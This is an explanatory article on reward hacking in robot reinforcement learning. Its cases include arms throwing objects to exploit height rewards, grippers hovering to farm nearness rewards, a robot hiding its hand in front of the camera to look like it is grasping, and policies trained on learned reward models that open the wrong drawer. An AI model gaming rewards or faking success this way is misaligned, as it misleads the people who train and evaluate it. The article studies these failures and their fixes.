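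One reward term in *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso* (2025) adds, at each step, the height of a box above its starting position, or zero if the box is lower. The term has no upper limit and doesn't penalize the policy when a thrown box falls to the floor.

With summed height, the break-even speed also depends on how long the intended hold lasts. For a hold at height *H* for *T* seconds it is

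break-even speed = (1.5 × *g*² × *H* × *T*)^(1/3)

In a 50-step, 2.5-second robosuite task, a throw must exceed about 4.2 m/s to earn more reward than holding the object at 0.2 m for the whole episode. With robosuite's default limit of 50 seconds, the required speed rises to 11.3 m/s, enough to throw the object 6.5 m up. Long episodes therefore protect against a single throw, as long as the policy keeps receiving reward for holding the object.

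Discounting weakens that protection, because the reward from a throw comes early. At 20 steps a second and a discount of 1 per cent a step, the break-even speed for the 5-second hold drops from 5.2 to about 4.7 m/s.

An arm that could catch the object and immediately throw it again at 4 m/s would fit six flights into 5 seconds and score 2.7, compared with 1.0 for holding the object. The object's average height during a flight is two thirds of its peak height, so any throw above 2.4 m/s would earn more than holding if the arm could repeat it without a pause. Repeated throwing is much harder to learn than a single throw because the arm must catch or bat the object every time.

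If the reward has no upper limit, the arm can score more by lifting the object above 0.2 m. Holding it at 0.8 m for the same 5 seconds would score 4.0, and a single throw would need a speed of 8.3 m/s to match that. A 6 m/s throw therefore earns more than the intended behaviour but less than holding the object at 0.8 m. A policy that settles on such a throw has found an exploit and is also stuck at a local optimum.

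### Simulated arms and speed limits

Throwing an object at 5.2 m/s is demanding for a robot arm. A joint 0.8 m from the hand has to turn slightly faster than one revolution per second to reach that speed. At 2 radians per second, or about a third of a revolution per second, the hand moves at 1.6 m/s. An object released at that speed rises 13 cm, so it earns less than one held at 0.2 m under either kind of reward.

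If a simulator has no realistic limits on joint speed and torque, the policy can learn movements that no motor could produce. A thrown object's height, summed over its flight, grows with the cube of its launch speed, so doubling the speed multiplies the reward for a throw by eight, while the reward for holding the object stays the same. A loose speed limit can therefore make throwing score higher than holding, without any change to the reward function. Violent movement also doesn't damage a simulated arm, so it doesn't reduce the reward unless the designer adds a penalty.

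*Aero Hand Open* (2026) describes a way to account for a real motor's limits in training. Its robotic hand moves its fingers with cables, and a larger change of command requires the motors to pull in more cable within one 50-millisecond step. The reward includes a penalty for such changes, which helps keep the policy within the motors' maximum speed. But the policy could still learn to throw an object if the reward for throwing exceeded the penalty. A hard limit, such as the 0.2 m/s limit in the hammering task, prevents the throw regardless of the reward.

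Errors in simulated contact can launch an object even when the arm moves slowly. According to *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), grasping policies often exploit physics that exists only in the simulator, usually unrealistic friction. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes simulated creatures that pushed into the floor between time steps and gained energy from the force that pushed them back out. A cube squeezed hard against a table might shoot upwards in the same way, and a limit on joint speed would not prevent it.

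### Ending the episode at a height

Many lifting tasks end as soon as the object reaches a set height. In *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026), for example, a simulated arm has to grasp a block and raise it by at least 17 cm, and the episode ends when the lift succeeds. If the program checks only the height, the block needs to be that high for just one time step.

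This reduces the speed a throw needs. An upward speed of 1.8 m/s is enough to reach 17 cm, and 0.63 m/s is enough for the 2 cm lift in SAPIEN's tutorial, which does not check for a grasp. Both speeds are far below the 5.2 m/s a throw needs to beat a 5-second hold on summed height, so even an arm with realistic speed limits might reach them.

Ending the episode while the object is still in the air also means that the policy loses no reward for the fall or for how far from the hand the object would have landed. A policy that throws the object receives the same success bonus as one that lifts it carefully.

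Throwing may even earn more reward than lifting, because the object reaches the required height sooner. Ignoring the time needed to speed up the hand, an object thrown at 1.8 m/s reaches 17 cm in about 0.2 seconds, while a hand rising at 0.2 m/s takes 0.85 seconds. At 20 steps a second, the throw saves about 13 steps. With a discount of 1 per cent a step, a bonus received 13 steps earlier is worth about 14 per cent more. A penalty for every step before success would also favour throwing.

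Succeeding early helps the policy only if the success bonus exceeds the rewards it could still have collected. The 17 cm task also gives the arm up to 4 points per step for keeping the block close to a target pose 20 cm above its starting position, and these rewards stop once the lift succeeds. If the bonus were too small, the policy would collect more reward by holding the block just below 17 cm, as can happen under SAPIEN's formula.

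## Staying near the object instead of finishing the task

A policy can earn more reward by holding a block just below the height that ends the episode than by finishing the task. A reward for nearness can have the same effect much earlier in the task. If each step spent close to a cube earns a small reward, a gripper that waits beside the cube keeps earning until the time limit, whereas one that completes the task may end the episode and forgo the reward from the remaining steps.

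Researchers ran into this problem in the 1990s. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards of the wrong mathematical form. In one case, designers rewarded a soccer robot for touching the ball. The robot learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

The other case is an experiment in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle went round in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point. Every lap included a stretch towards the goal, which earned a reward, and a stretch away from it, which brought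 no penalty.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) simplifies the bicycle example to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. The bicycle loses 1 point for each step along the row and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step forward. A step forward followed by a step back now earns 2 − 1 = 1 point. With no time limit, the bicycle can shuttle between two positions and eventually collect more points than it would by riding straight to the goal.

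### Grippers that hover beside a cube

Robot arms today show similar behaviour. One example is the forum user's replacement arm, which approached the cube but never picked it up. Frizza (2026) describes another example in more detail in *Debugging a new RL manipulation environment*, and traces it to the simulated scene instead of the reward.

Frizza adapted a working lifting task from one robot arm to another, the XArm Lite6. To make learning as easy as possible, Frizza gave the policy the distance from gripper to cube as a number, with no camera images. The gripper came close to the cube, shaking slightly, but never lifted it.

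Frizza spent much of the debugging on the reward, adding a term for closing the fingers near the cube, changing how steeply the nearness and height terms rose, and adjusting the weights. None of these changes turned out to be necessary. The cube was too big for the gripper, the policy's commands did not include the fingers, and a penalty meant for the arm's joints discouraged the fingers from opening and closing fully. The simulated contact was also so poor that the fingers sank into the cube and slid off it, and Frizza could not pick the cube up properly even when controlling the arm by hand.

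Frizza improved the grip by replacing the detailed finger shapes with plain boxes and changing the friction settings. Training succeeded only after Frizza also made the joint motors less stiff, which reduced the shaking. The policy then learned best with the original rewards.

One developer changed many things in turn, so the log does not show how much each fault contributed. It does show that hovering alone is not evidence of a bad reward. If the fingers cannot hold the cube, waiting beside it may be the best policy available under a perfectly good reward. Comparing returns would not have found this fault, because there was no successful lift to compare with. Trying the lift by hand did. (The log also records a cube shooting out at high speed after the gripper squeezed it against the robot's base, so errors in simulated contact really can launch objects.)

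### How large the success bonus has to be

When the environment works, arithmetic shows whether the reward favours hovering. Suppose the arm earns 0.125 for each step near the cube, an episode lasts at most 150 steps, and success ends it with a one-time bonus. Hovering for the whole episode earns 150 × 0.125 = 18.75. An arm that finishes at step 60 earns 7.5 for nearness plus the bonus, so hovering is the better policy if the bonus is below 11.25.

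The break-even bonus equals the nearness reward the arm gives up by finishing, so it is larger for a fast arm than for a slow one.

| Success at step | Nearness reward collected | Nearness reward given up | Bonus needed to beat hovering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.75 | 15.00 | over 15.00 |
| 60 | 7.50 | 11.25 | over 11.25 |
| 100 | 12.50 | 6.25 | over 6.25 |
| 140 | 17.50 | 1.25 | over 1.25 |

With discounting at 1 per cent a step, the break-even bonus for finishing at step 60 falls from 11.25 to about 7.4.

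In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation with Concept Networks*, Gudimella, Story and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated Jaco arm to stack a block on a cube by learning separate skills for positioning the hand, lifting and stacking. Their general rule, which they applied to lifting, is to make the success bonus larger than the total reward the arm could still earn by staying in the highest-reward unfinished state until the time limit.

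Another unfinished state often earns more reward than hovering. If the arm in the example could also earn 0.5 per step by holding the cube just short of its target, finishing at step 60 would forfeit 90 × 0.5 = 45 over the remaining steps. A bonus of 20, though more than enough to outweigh hovering, would then be too small.

A large bonus makes finishing better than never finishing, but it does not stop the arm from delaying. In the original example with a bonus of 20, finishing at step 60 earns 27.5, while waiting beside the cube and finishing at step 149 earns 38.6. A policy that can complete the task reliably therefore earns the most reward by waiting until the last moment to finish.

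Gudimella and colleagues deal with this by multiplying both the shaping rewards and the bonus by 1 − *t*/*t*<sub>max</sub>, where *t* is the current step and *t*<sub>max</sub> is the time limit. The factor falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the episode. In the example, finishing at step 60 now earns 18.0 and finishing at step 149 earns only 9.6. A discount of 1 per cent a step also removes the incentive to delay if the bonus is more than 12.5, because each step of delay then takes 1 per cent off the bonus, which is more than the 0.125 it earns.

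Their finished system stacked the block in all 500 test episodes. This result cannot be credited to the bonus rule, because the team also used hand-written controllers for part of the movement and ended training episodes early when the arm strayed.

Even with a sufficient bonus, the policy can keep hovering throughout training because early attempts mostly fail, which is also why the stacking arm kept collecting its grasp reward. If one attempt in ten succeeds and each failure puts the cube out of reach, an attempt at step 60 earns more reward on average than hovering only when the bonus exceeds 112.5.

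### Charging for time

Another repair is to subtract a fixed penalty at every step. If the penalty is 0.2, the arm still loses 0.075 per step of hovering after the nearness reward is added. Hovering for the whole episode scores −11.25, while finishing at step 60 scores −4.5 before any bonus. The sooner the arm finishes, the higher its total reward.

With this penalty, a policy also gains by ending the episode early in any other way, as Irpan's simulated agent did by leaving the permitted area at once. Zhai, Raimondi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Throw*, had to handle both problems when training a small drone to throw a tennis ball hanging from it on a rope. They applied a constant penalty for each step before the release, so that the policy would throw the ball instead of hovering indefinitely. But that penalty alone can lead a policy to drop the ball immediately, wherever the drone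 is.

The solution was to reward the policy for an accurate release. When it releases the ball, the policy receives a reward that shrinks exponentially with the distance between the predicted landing point and the target, minus a penalty for a long flight. A hasty drop avoids the penalty for carrying the ball but loses most of the accuracy reward. On average, the real drone landed the ball within about 8 to 11 cm of targets 1.5 to 2.5 m away.

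Designers can also let the episode continue after success and keep rewarding the finished state, as Popov and colleagues did for brick stacking. At 1 point per step, the finished state earns 90 points over the last 90 steps, compared with 11.25 for hovering at 0.125 points per step.

### Potential-based shaping

All these repairs require the designer to balance one reward against another. Potential-based shaping removes the need for that by changing how the robot earns the extra reward. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to every state of the scene, such as a higher number when the gripper is nearer the cube. When the scene moves from state *s* to state *s′*, the extra reward is

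F = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor, for example 0.99. Apart from that factor, the robot earns the change in potential and not its level. In Klassen's bicycle example, each step forward still earns an extra 3 points, but each step back now loses 3. A step forward and a step back together cost 2 points, exactly as they did without shaping.

The cancellation works for any sequence of states. Write Φ₀ for the potential at the start, Φ₁ after one step, and so on. Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

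(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Both γΦ₁ and γ²Φ₂ appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, making this a telescoping sum. Over *T* steps the total is γ<sup>T</sup>Φ<sub>T</sub> − Φ₀, whatever happened in between. If the designer sets the potential at the end of the episode to zero, only −Φ₀ remains, which depends on the starting state, and the policy does not control that. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy without shaping is still the best with it.

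The same argument applies to each decision within an episode. Let Q(*s*, *a*) be the highest expected return available after taking action *a* in state *s*. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits that return into the next reward R and the best return from the following state:

Q(*s*, *a*) = average of [R + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*)]

The average covers the possible next states *s′*, and the maximum covers the next actions *a′*. The proof that Klassen presents subtracts Φ(*s*) from both sides, then adds and subtracts γΦ(*s′*) inside the brackets:

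Q(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*) = average of [R + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) + γ max (Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Φ(*s′*))]

This is the Bellman equation for a task whose reward is R + F, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a given state by the same Φ(*s*), so the action with the highest value does not change. The relation holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

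Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the extra reward does not have this form and is not just a rescaling of the original reward, it may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. A reward for nearness at every step can still work in a particular task if the success bonus is large enough, but the designer has to check.

In the hovering example, let the potential be 0.125 next to the cube and 0 far away. Approaching the cube gives a one-time reward of about 0.124. Each further step of hovering gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.125 − 0.125, or about −0.001. If the final potential is set to zero, any positive success bonus makes finishing better than hovering.

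### Height as a potential

Potential-based shaping can also cancel the reward for a throw. Suppose Φ is the height of an object above the table in metres. Without discounting, a policy that throws the object upwards from the table at 4 m/s earns 0.82 as the object rises and loses 0.82 as it falls back to the table, so the throw earns nothing net. The total is also zero with discounting, because it depends only on the first and last heights, which are both zero. A reward for each new maximum height would instead let the policy keep the 0.82.

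Holding the object up earns no continuing reward either. The shaping only guides the arm towards the lift, so the reward for holding has to come from the task reward.

The cancellation fails if the episode ends while the object is in the air and the program does not subtract the final potential. At 20 steps a second, a policy that throws the object about eight steps before a time limit ends the episode with the object near its peak. It would keep almost all of the 0.82 in shaping reward, more than the 0.2 that an arm keeps by holding the object at 0.2 m. Lifting tasks that end when the object reaches a set height have the same flaw.

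Treating the potential after the last step as zero fixes this. The final extra reward is then −Φ(*s*), so if the object is at 0.82 m, the policy loses 0.82 at the end and the total extra reward returns to zero. The deduction applies even when the lift succeeds, but it does not favour failure, because the total returns to zero however the episode ends.

Settling the potential does not fix a faulty success test. A throw that reaches the required height would still earn the full bonus, and moving the table would still count as moving the block.

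### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem identifies which policy is best but doesn't cover how long training takes to find it. Many algorithms keep a running estimate of Q for each action. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that adding potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as starting those estimates at Φ. Shaping therefore helps in the way a good first guess does, and a poor guess may help little or even slow learning down.

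The ideal potential for each state would be the best return still available from it. Klassen points out that this would make the remaining problem easy, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task. In practice the designer estimates them. Ng and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the chosen direction 80 per cent of the time, and in a random direction otherwise. One of their potentials was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps left.

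They built another for a task with five subgoals in a fixed order, four flags and then the goal. If *n* subgoals are complete and a direct trip to the goal takes about *t* steps, the potential is

Φ = −*t* × (5 − *n* − 0.5) / 5

The formula estimates the remaining work from the share of subgoals left, and the 0.5 comes from assuming that the agent is halfway to the next one. A designer could treat reaching, grasping and lifting as subgoals in the same way. An arm that repeatedly grasped and released a cube would then gain nothing overall.

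*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compares potential-based reward terms with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and finds that the potential-based terms speed up learning only marginally. They were much less sensitive to their weights, however, so a designer would need less trial and error to tune them.

### Robo-Dopamine and the semantic trap

*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to supply the potential. The network estimates how far a task has progressed, from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. It learned to do this from more than 3,400 hours of video of robots and people, and one human demonstration adapts it to a new task. The arm's reward is 1 for completion plus γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), where Φ is the estimated progress.

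The formula is meant to avoid what Tan and colleagues call a "semantic trap", in which the policy goes to states with high estimated progress and stays there instead of completing the task. They derive the trap from a simpler reward, the increase in progress, Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*). Because this reward omits γ, the increments no longer cancel under discounting. Apart from a constant, the return becomes (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of progress over all later steps, so the policy earns reward for staying where estimated progress is high.

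Under this simpler reward, a policy at 0.9 still gains the last 0.1 by completing the task, so whether it stops at 0.9 depends largely on risk. Suppose an attempt to finish either succeeds or loses all the progress for good. Success gains 0.1, failure loses 0.9, and waiting changes nothing, so the attempt is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time. With γ included and a separate reward for completion, waiting forever loses 0.9 in total, the same as failing, so any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

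An experiment on three real tasks supports the diagnosis. The full system succeeded 85.0 per cent of the time, compared with 41.3 per cent without the policy-invariant form of shaping. Tan and colleagues report that the arm stopped in states that were nearly good enough.

They also compared the system with reinforcement learning from a sparse reward. The last two columns give the number of attempts needed to reach 80 per cent of the final success rate.

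| Method | Success, 10 simulated tasks | Success, 8 real tasks | Attempts, simulated | Attempts, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 79.9% | 68.0% | 560 | 183 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 81.0% | 95.2% | 395 | 150 |

In simulation, learning was faster and final success was almost the same, as the theory would predict. The much larger gain on real robots is harder to interpret, because the two methods also used different training algorithms there.

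The guarantee depends on the completion reward being correct, and in this system the same model also determines that reward. The system counts the task as complete when the model's progress estimate reaches 0.95, so a policy can also earn the completion reward in a scene that misleads the model.

### Using heuristic rewards under a constraint

In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2024) question whether keeping the best policy unchanged is the right aim. Keeping it unchanged guarantees a good result with unlimited data, but real training stops long before that. Their method, HEPO, keeps ordinary shaping rewards, which they call heuristic rewards, and tries to stop the policy from collecting them at the expense of the task.

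HEPO trains two policies at once. One learns from the heuristic reward alone. The other has to maximise the task return J plus the heuristic return H, on condition that it does at least as well at the task as the first:

maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π<sub>H</sub>)

Here π is the policy that HEPO aims to produce and π<sub>H</sub> is the one trained only on the heuristic reward. The program enforces the condition by multiplying the task reward by 1 + α. If π does worse than π<sub>H</sub> at the task, α increases and the task reward counts for more; if π does better, α decreases. Each policy supplies half of the practice episodes and both learn from all of them, so HEPO needs no more episodes than ordinary training.

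Lee and colleagues tested the method on 29 simulated tasks, 20 of which involve two-handed manipulation, with five training runs per task. They scaled the task return so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the heuristic reward scores 1, and averaged the middle half of the runs.

| Training reward | Scaled task return |
|---|---|
| HEPO | 1.13 |
| Heuristic reward only | 0.98 |
| Task and heuristic rewards, added together | 0.84 |
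| Task reward only | 0.17 |
| Task reward with potential-based shaping | 0.02 |

Potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping. This does not contradict the theorem, whose guarantee does not cover performance after a limited number of episodes, but it is a strong reason not to rely on that guarantee to produce a working policy. The test also put the method at a disadvantage, because Lee and colleagues used the existing heuristic reward as the potential. That heuristic was designed as a reward for each step, not as an estimate of future return. A potential designed to estimate future return might have done better.

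In another experiment, twelve graduate students each wrote a heuristic reward for a simulated arm that opens a cabinet. Across the twelve rewards, HEPO scored 0.94 and training on the heuristic reward alone scored 0.44. One student set the penalty on the arm's actions to 1 instead of the original reward's 7.5. With this student's reward, HEPO scored 1.68 and training on the heuristic alone scored 0.30. But two students gave the distance term the wrong sign, which rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet, and both methods scored zero with those rewards.

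Lee and colleagues acknowledge that HEPO is not guaranteed to reach the best policy. Its constraint also has no effect when the heuristic policy never completes the task. In the nearness example, a heuristic policy that hovers for all 150 steps has a task return of zero, so a second policy that also hovers satisfies the constraint and α does not increase. If success earns 1 point and ends the episode at step 60, finishing earns more than hovering only if 1 + α is already above 11.25.

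## Looking successful to a camera

Hand-written rewards rely on exact measurements from a simulator. A real robot often has only camera images, and some goals, such as a neatly folded shirt, are hard to express in coordinates. Designers can instead use a learned reward model, a neural network that scores the robot's behaviour, usually from images and a written instruction. The policy then earns reward for how the scene looks, so a failure that looks like success can also earn reward.

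### A hand between the camera and the object

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and choose the one with the better behaviour. A neural network then learned a reward that would explain their choices. If the network predicts total rewards of R₁ and R₂ for two clips, the probability that a person prefers the first is

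P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

A clip that scores 1 point higher should therefore win 73 per cent of comparisons, and one that scores 2 points higher 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Meanwhile, the policy learns from the predicted reward, and its latest attempts become new clips to compare. With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks.

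OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same project, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it. Krakovna and colleagues credit this case to the research paper, but none of the paper's eight robotics tasks involves grasping. The evidence is a short description and an animation, with no count of the training runs that ended this way.

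The trick works because an ordinary camera records the direction of each visible point but not its distance. Suppose the camera is 2 m from a ball, and a hand 10 cm wide spans 25 pixels at that distance. If the hand is 10 cm to the left of its proper place, it appears 25 pixels out of place. If it is 10 cm too close to the camera, it still covers the ball but spans about 26 pixels instead of 25, a difference that a person watching a two-second clip could easily miss.

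OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators estimate depth, and reports that this solved the problem. A second camera at the side would be another option, because it would show the 10 cm gap.

More comparisons from the same viewpoint would probably not have helped. Christiano and colleagues found that people need to keep giving feedback during training so they can mark down exploits as they appear. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start, a policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced endless rallies. But an evaluator who mistakes a false grasp for a real one will keep rewarding it. The method assumes that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which allows for occasional slips, but the misleading view pushed every evaluator towards the same mistake. Even a reward model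 that received the exact position of the hand would have learned from those mistaken choices.

### Reward models trained on robot video

Newer reward models learn from large collections of robot video, so designers can apply them to a new task without asking people for more comparisons. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built *Robometer* by training a general image and text model, with about 4 billion parameters, on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. For each frame, Robometer estimates how far the task has progressed and how likely the robot is to have succeeded.

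Successful demonstrations are easy to label because progress can rise from 0 to 1 over the recording. Failed attempts have no such labels, so Liang and colleagues also trained Robometer to choose the better of two videos. Some pairs contain a success and a failure at the same task. Others contain a normal video and a version that runs partly backwards, to represent progress made and then undone. A third kind pairs videos of two different tasks, where the better video is the one that fits the instruction. In tests of robot learning, Robometer led to success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative.

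Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained models that watch a whole episode and give it a progress score from 1 to 5. Most of their source videos showed successful attempts, so they created failures by changing a video's instruction or cutting the video short. They also built a benchmark of 2,831 robot episodes whose scores people had checked. Their two models came first and fourth of the 22 they tested.

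To test whether accuracy on such a benchmark matters for training, Lee and colleagues trained policies on three simulated tasks using reward models of varying accuracy. Policies did better with the more accurate models, with a correlation of 0.83. They concluded that testing a reward model on recorded episodes effectively predicts how useful it will be in training. That is reasonable as a general tendency, but an average error doesn't show which failures receive high scores.

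### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested both reward models on a task where the instruction specifies one of several similar objects. A simulated arm faces a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open and is told to open the middle drawer. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. An unsuccessful attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the arm has pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

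The arm used a diffusion policy, which produces each short sequence of commands by refining random numbers in several steps. After learning from demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of 512 test episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. Luo and colleagues then trained it for 5,040 more episodes, using Robometer's estimate of the probability of success at the end of each episode as the reward. For comparison, they trained the same policy using true completion as the reward, which the simulator calculates from how far the middle drawer has opened.

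| Training reward | Change in success, points | Change in wrong-drawer failures, points |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, larger model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-drawer failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in all five training runs that used Robometer as the reward. In the five runs that used true completion as the reward, the change ranged from −0.4 to +4.1 points. The task, starting policy and training algorithm were the same, so the difference comes from the reward.

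A designer who monitored only the success rate would have seen a partly misleading improvement. Over eight runs with Robometer, about half of the 10-point gain in success came from attempts that opened the middle drawer but also pulled the upper one more than 20 mm further out. With true completion, such attempts contributed only 3.7 points of the 14.5-point gain.

In Robometer's published training recipe, the policy loses 1 point at each step as a time penalty but gets back up to 1 point for estimated progress, and the episode ends once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer episodes, the estimate passed this threshold in 89 per cent of wrong-drawer failures but only 73 per cent of successes. It also did so earlier in the failures, on average at step 236 of 300, compared with step 295 in the successes. Opening the wrong drawer was therefore a quicker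 and more reliable way to stop losing points.

The effect also appeared on a physical arm. For each reward, Luo and colleagues ran 120 trials on a real cabinet, using three of the policies trained with that reward and no further training.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

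The 14.2-point gap in wrong-drawer failures has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its size on real hardware is uncertain. Its direction is the same as in simulation.

### How good overall accuracy hides the error

AUROC is a common measure of how well a model separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On the starting policy's episodes, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, but it was only 0.539 when the failures included only wrong-drawer attempts.

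The overall figure is high because most failures are easy to recognise. The starting policy produced 88 successes, 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 other failures, and in most of the other failures the arm made little progress. If someone randomly drew 1,000 pairs, each with one success and one failure, about 830 would contain one of these other failures.

| Failure in the pair | Pairs | AUROC | Pairs with the success scored higher |
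|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drawer | 170 | 0.539 | 92 |
| Any other failure | 830 | 0.914 | 759 |
| All failures | 1,000 | 0.850 | 851 |

The last row differs by one pair because of rounding. If Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76.

To test what Robometer responded to, Luo and colleagues scored the same videos again with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the average scores for both right-drawer and wrong-drawer attempts fell below 0.02, so the instruction did affect the scores. But when they changed "middle drawer" to "top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher, averaging 0.75 against 0.60 for attempts that opened only the top drawer, which was now the correct one. Robometer distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but did not reliably identify which drawer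 the instruction meant.

The training data may explain this. Robometer can often choose correctly between videos of two different tasks from the general action or the surroundings alone. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the right action on the wrong object in the same scene. RoboReward's method of changing a video's instruction could produce such examples, yet its larger model made the same mistake. A few such examples among many easier ones may not be enough.

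### Why success and failure rise together

A simplified description of training explains how one reward can increase both outcomes. In KL-regularised training, the policy maximises its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour:

maximise (average reward) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting policy, π is the new one, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the episode probabilities have changed, with zero meaning no change. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Under the best π, the probability of each episode is its original probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

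The following example uses the starting policy's outcomes and their average Robometer scores, with β set to 0.5 for illustration. It treats every episode with the same outcome as having the same score.

| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(score/0.5) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% |

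Opening the right drawer earns the highest score, but opening the wrong one also becomes more common. Both score well above the overall average of 0.32, so both replace failures in which the arm does little. When a strong penalty allows the policy to change only slightly, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward exceeds that of competing episodes.

Luo and colleagues repeated the calculation using each episode's score. For the reward gained in training, it predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-drawer failures. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula is only an approximation here, because the training algorithm limits the size of each update differently and can create behaviour that the starting policy never showed.

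Stopping early does not avoid the problem. In a second drawer experiment, which began from a policy already trained on both reward models, wrong-drawer failures rose alongside success at every checkpoint. Stronger optimisation can be worse, because the highest scores then matter most. Of the 16 highest-scoring episodes among 20,992 in that experiment, 13 were wrong-drawer failures. In another setup, the policy could only choose which of 24 fixed sequences of random numbers to refine into commands. In one training run there, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, a drop that monitoring the success rate would have caught, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

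### Predicting the wrong stack

Luo and colleagues also made predictions for a second task before training on it. The arm has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy mostly chooses a cube by position, regardless of colour. A policy that stacks the decoy more often therefore stacks the correct cube less often, so the useful comparison is between the scores of those two outcomes.

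Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with a cube from one particular position. When a nearly identical red decoy was in that position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. The rule therefore predicted that training would increase wrong stacks, and they rose from 20 to 69 per cent. When the two cubes swapped places, correct stacks scored 0.73 and wrong ones 0.52. The rule now predicted no increase in wrong stacks, and training reduced them from 18 per cent to zero.

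The third case mixed episodes with a red decoy and episodes with a blue one, both in the favoured position. Robometer gave stacks of the blue cube very low scores. Because the policy chose positions in much the same way for both colours, the low scores for blue outweighed the high scores for red. Wrong stacks again fell from 18 per cent to zero, as predicted.

The same comparison can be used as a check before training. A designer runs the starting policy, labels the outcomes, scores the videos and compares the average scores. In the experiments this took 120 to 512 episodes, few enough for a person to label by hand, whereas a single training run used 5,040. The rule predicted correctly in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of those predictions before training. But the designer must know which kind of failure to look for. Someone who had not thought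 of false grasps would have mislabeled the episodes in which the hand was in front of the camera.

### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues repaired the reward by changing the images that Robometer receives. After each episode, the program restores the simulator's saved state for each of the eight frames that Robometer scores, returns every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position, and re-renders the scene. If the arm opened only the upper drawer, that drawer now appears as it was at the start, and the apparent progress disappears.

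This reduced the average score of wrong-drawer failures in the starting policy's episodes from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The average score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the repaired reward increased success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, about the same changes as training on true completion produced. On the physical arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials and succeeded in 18.3 per cent.

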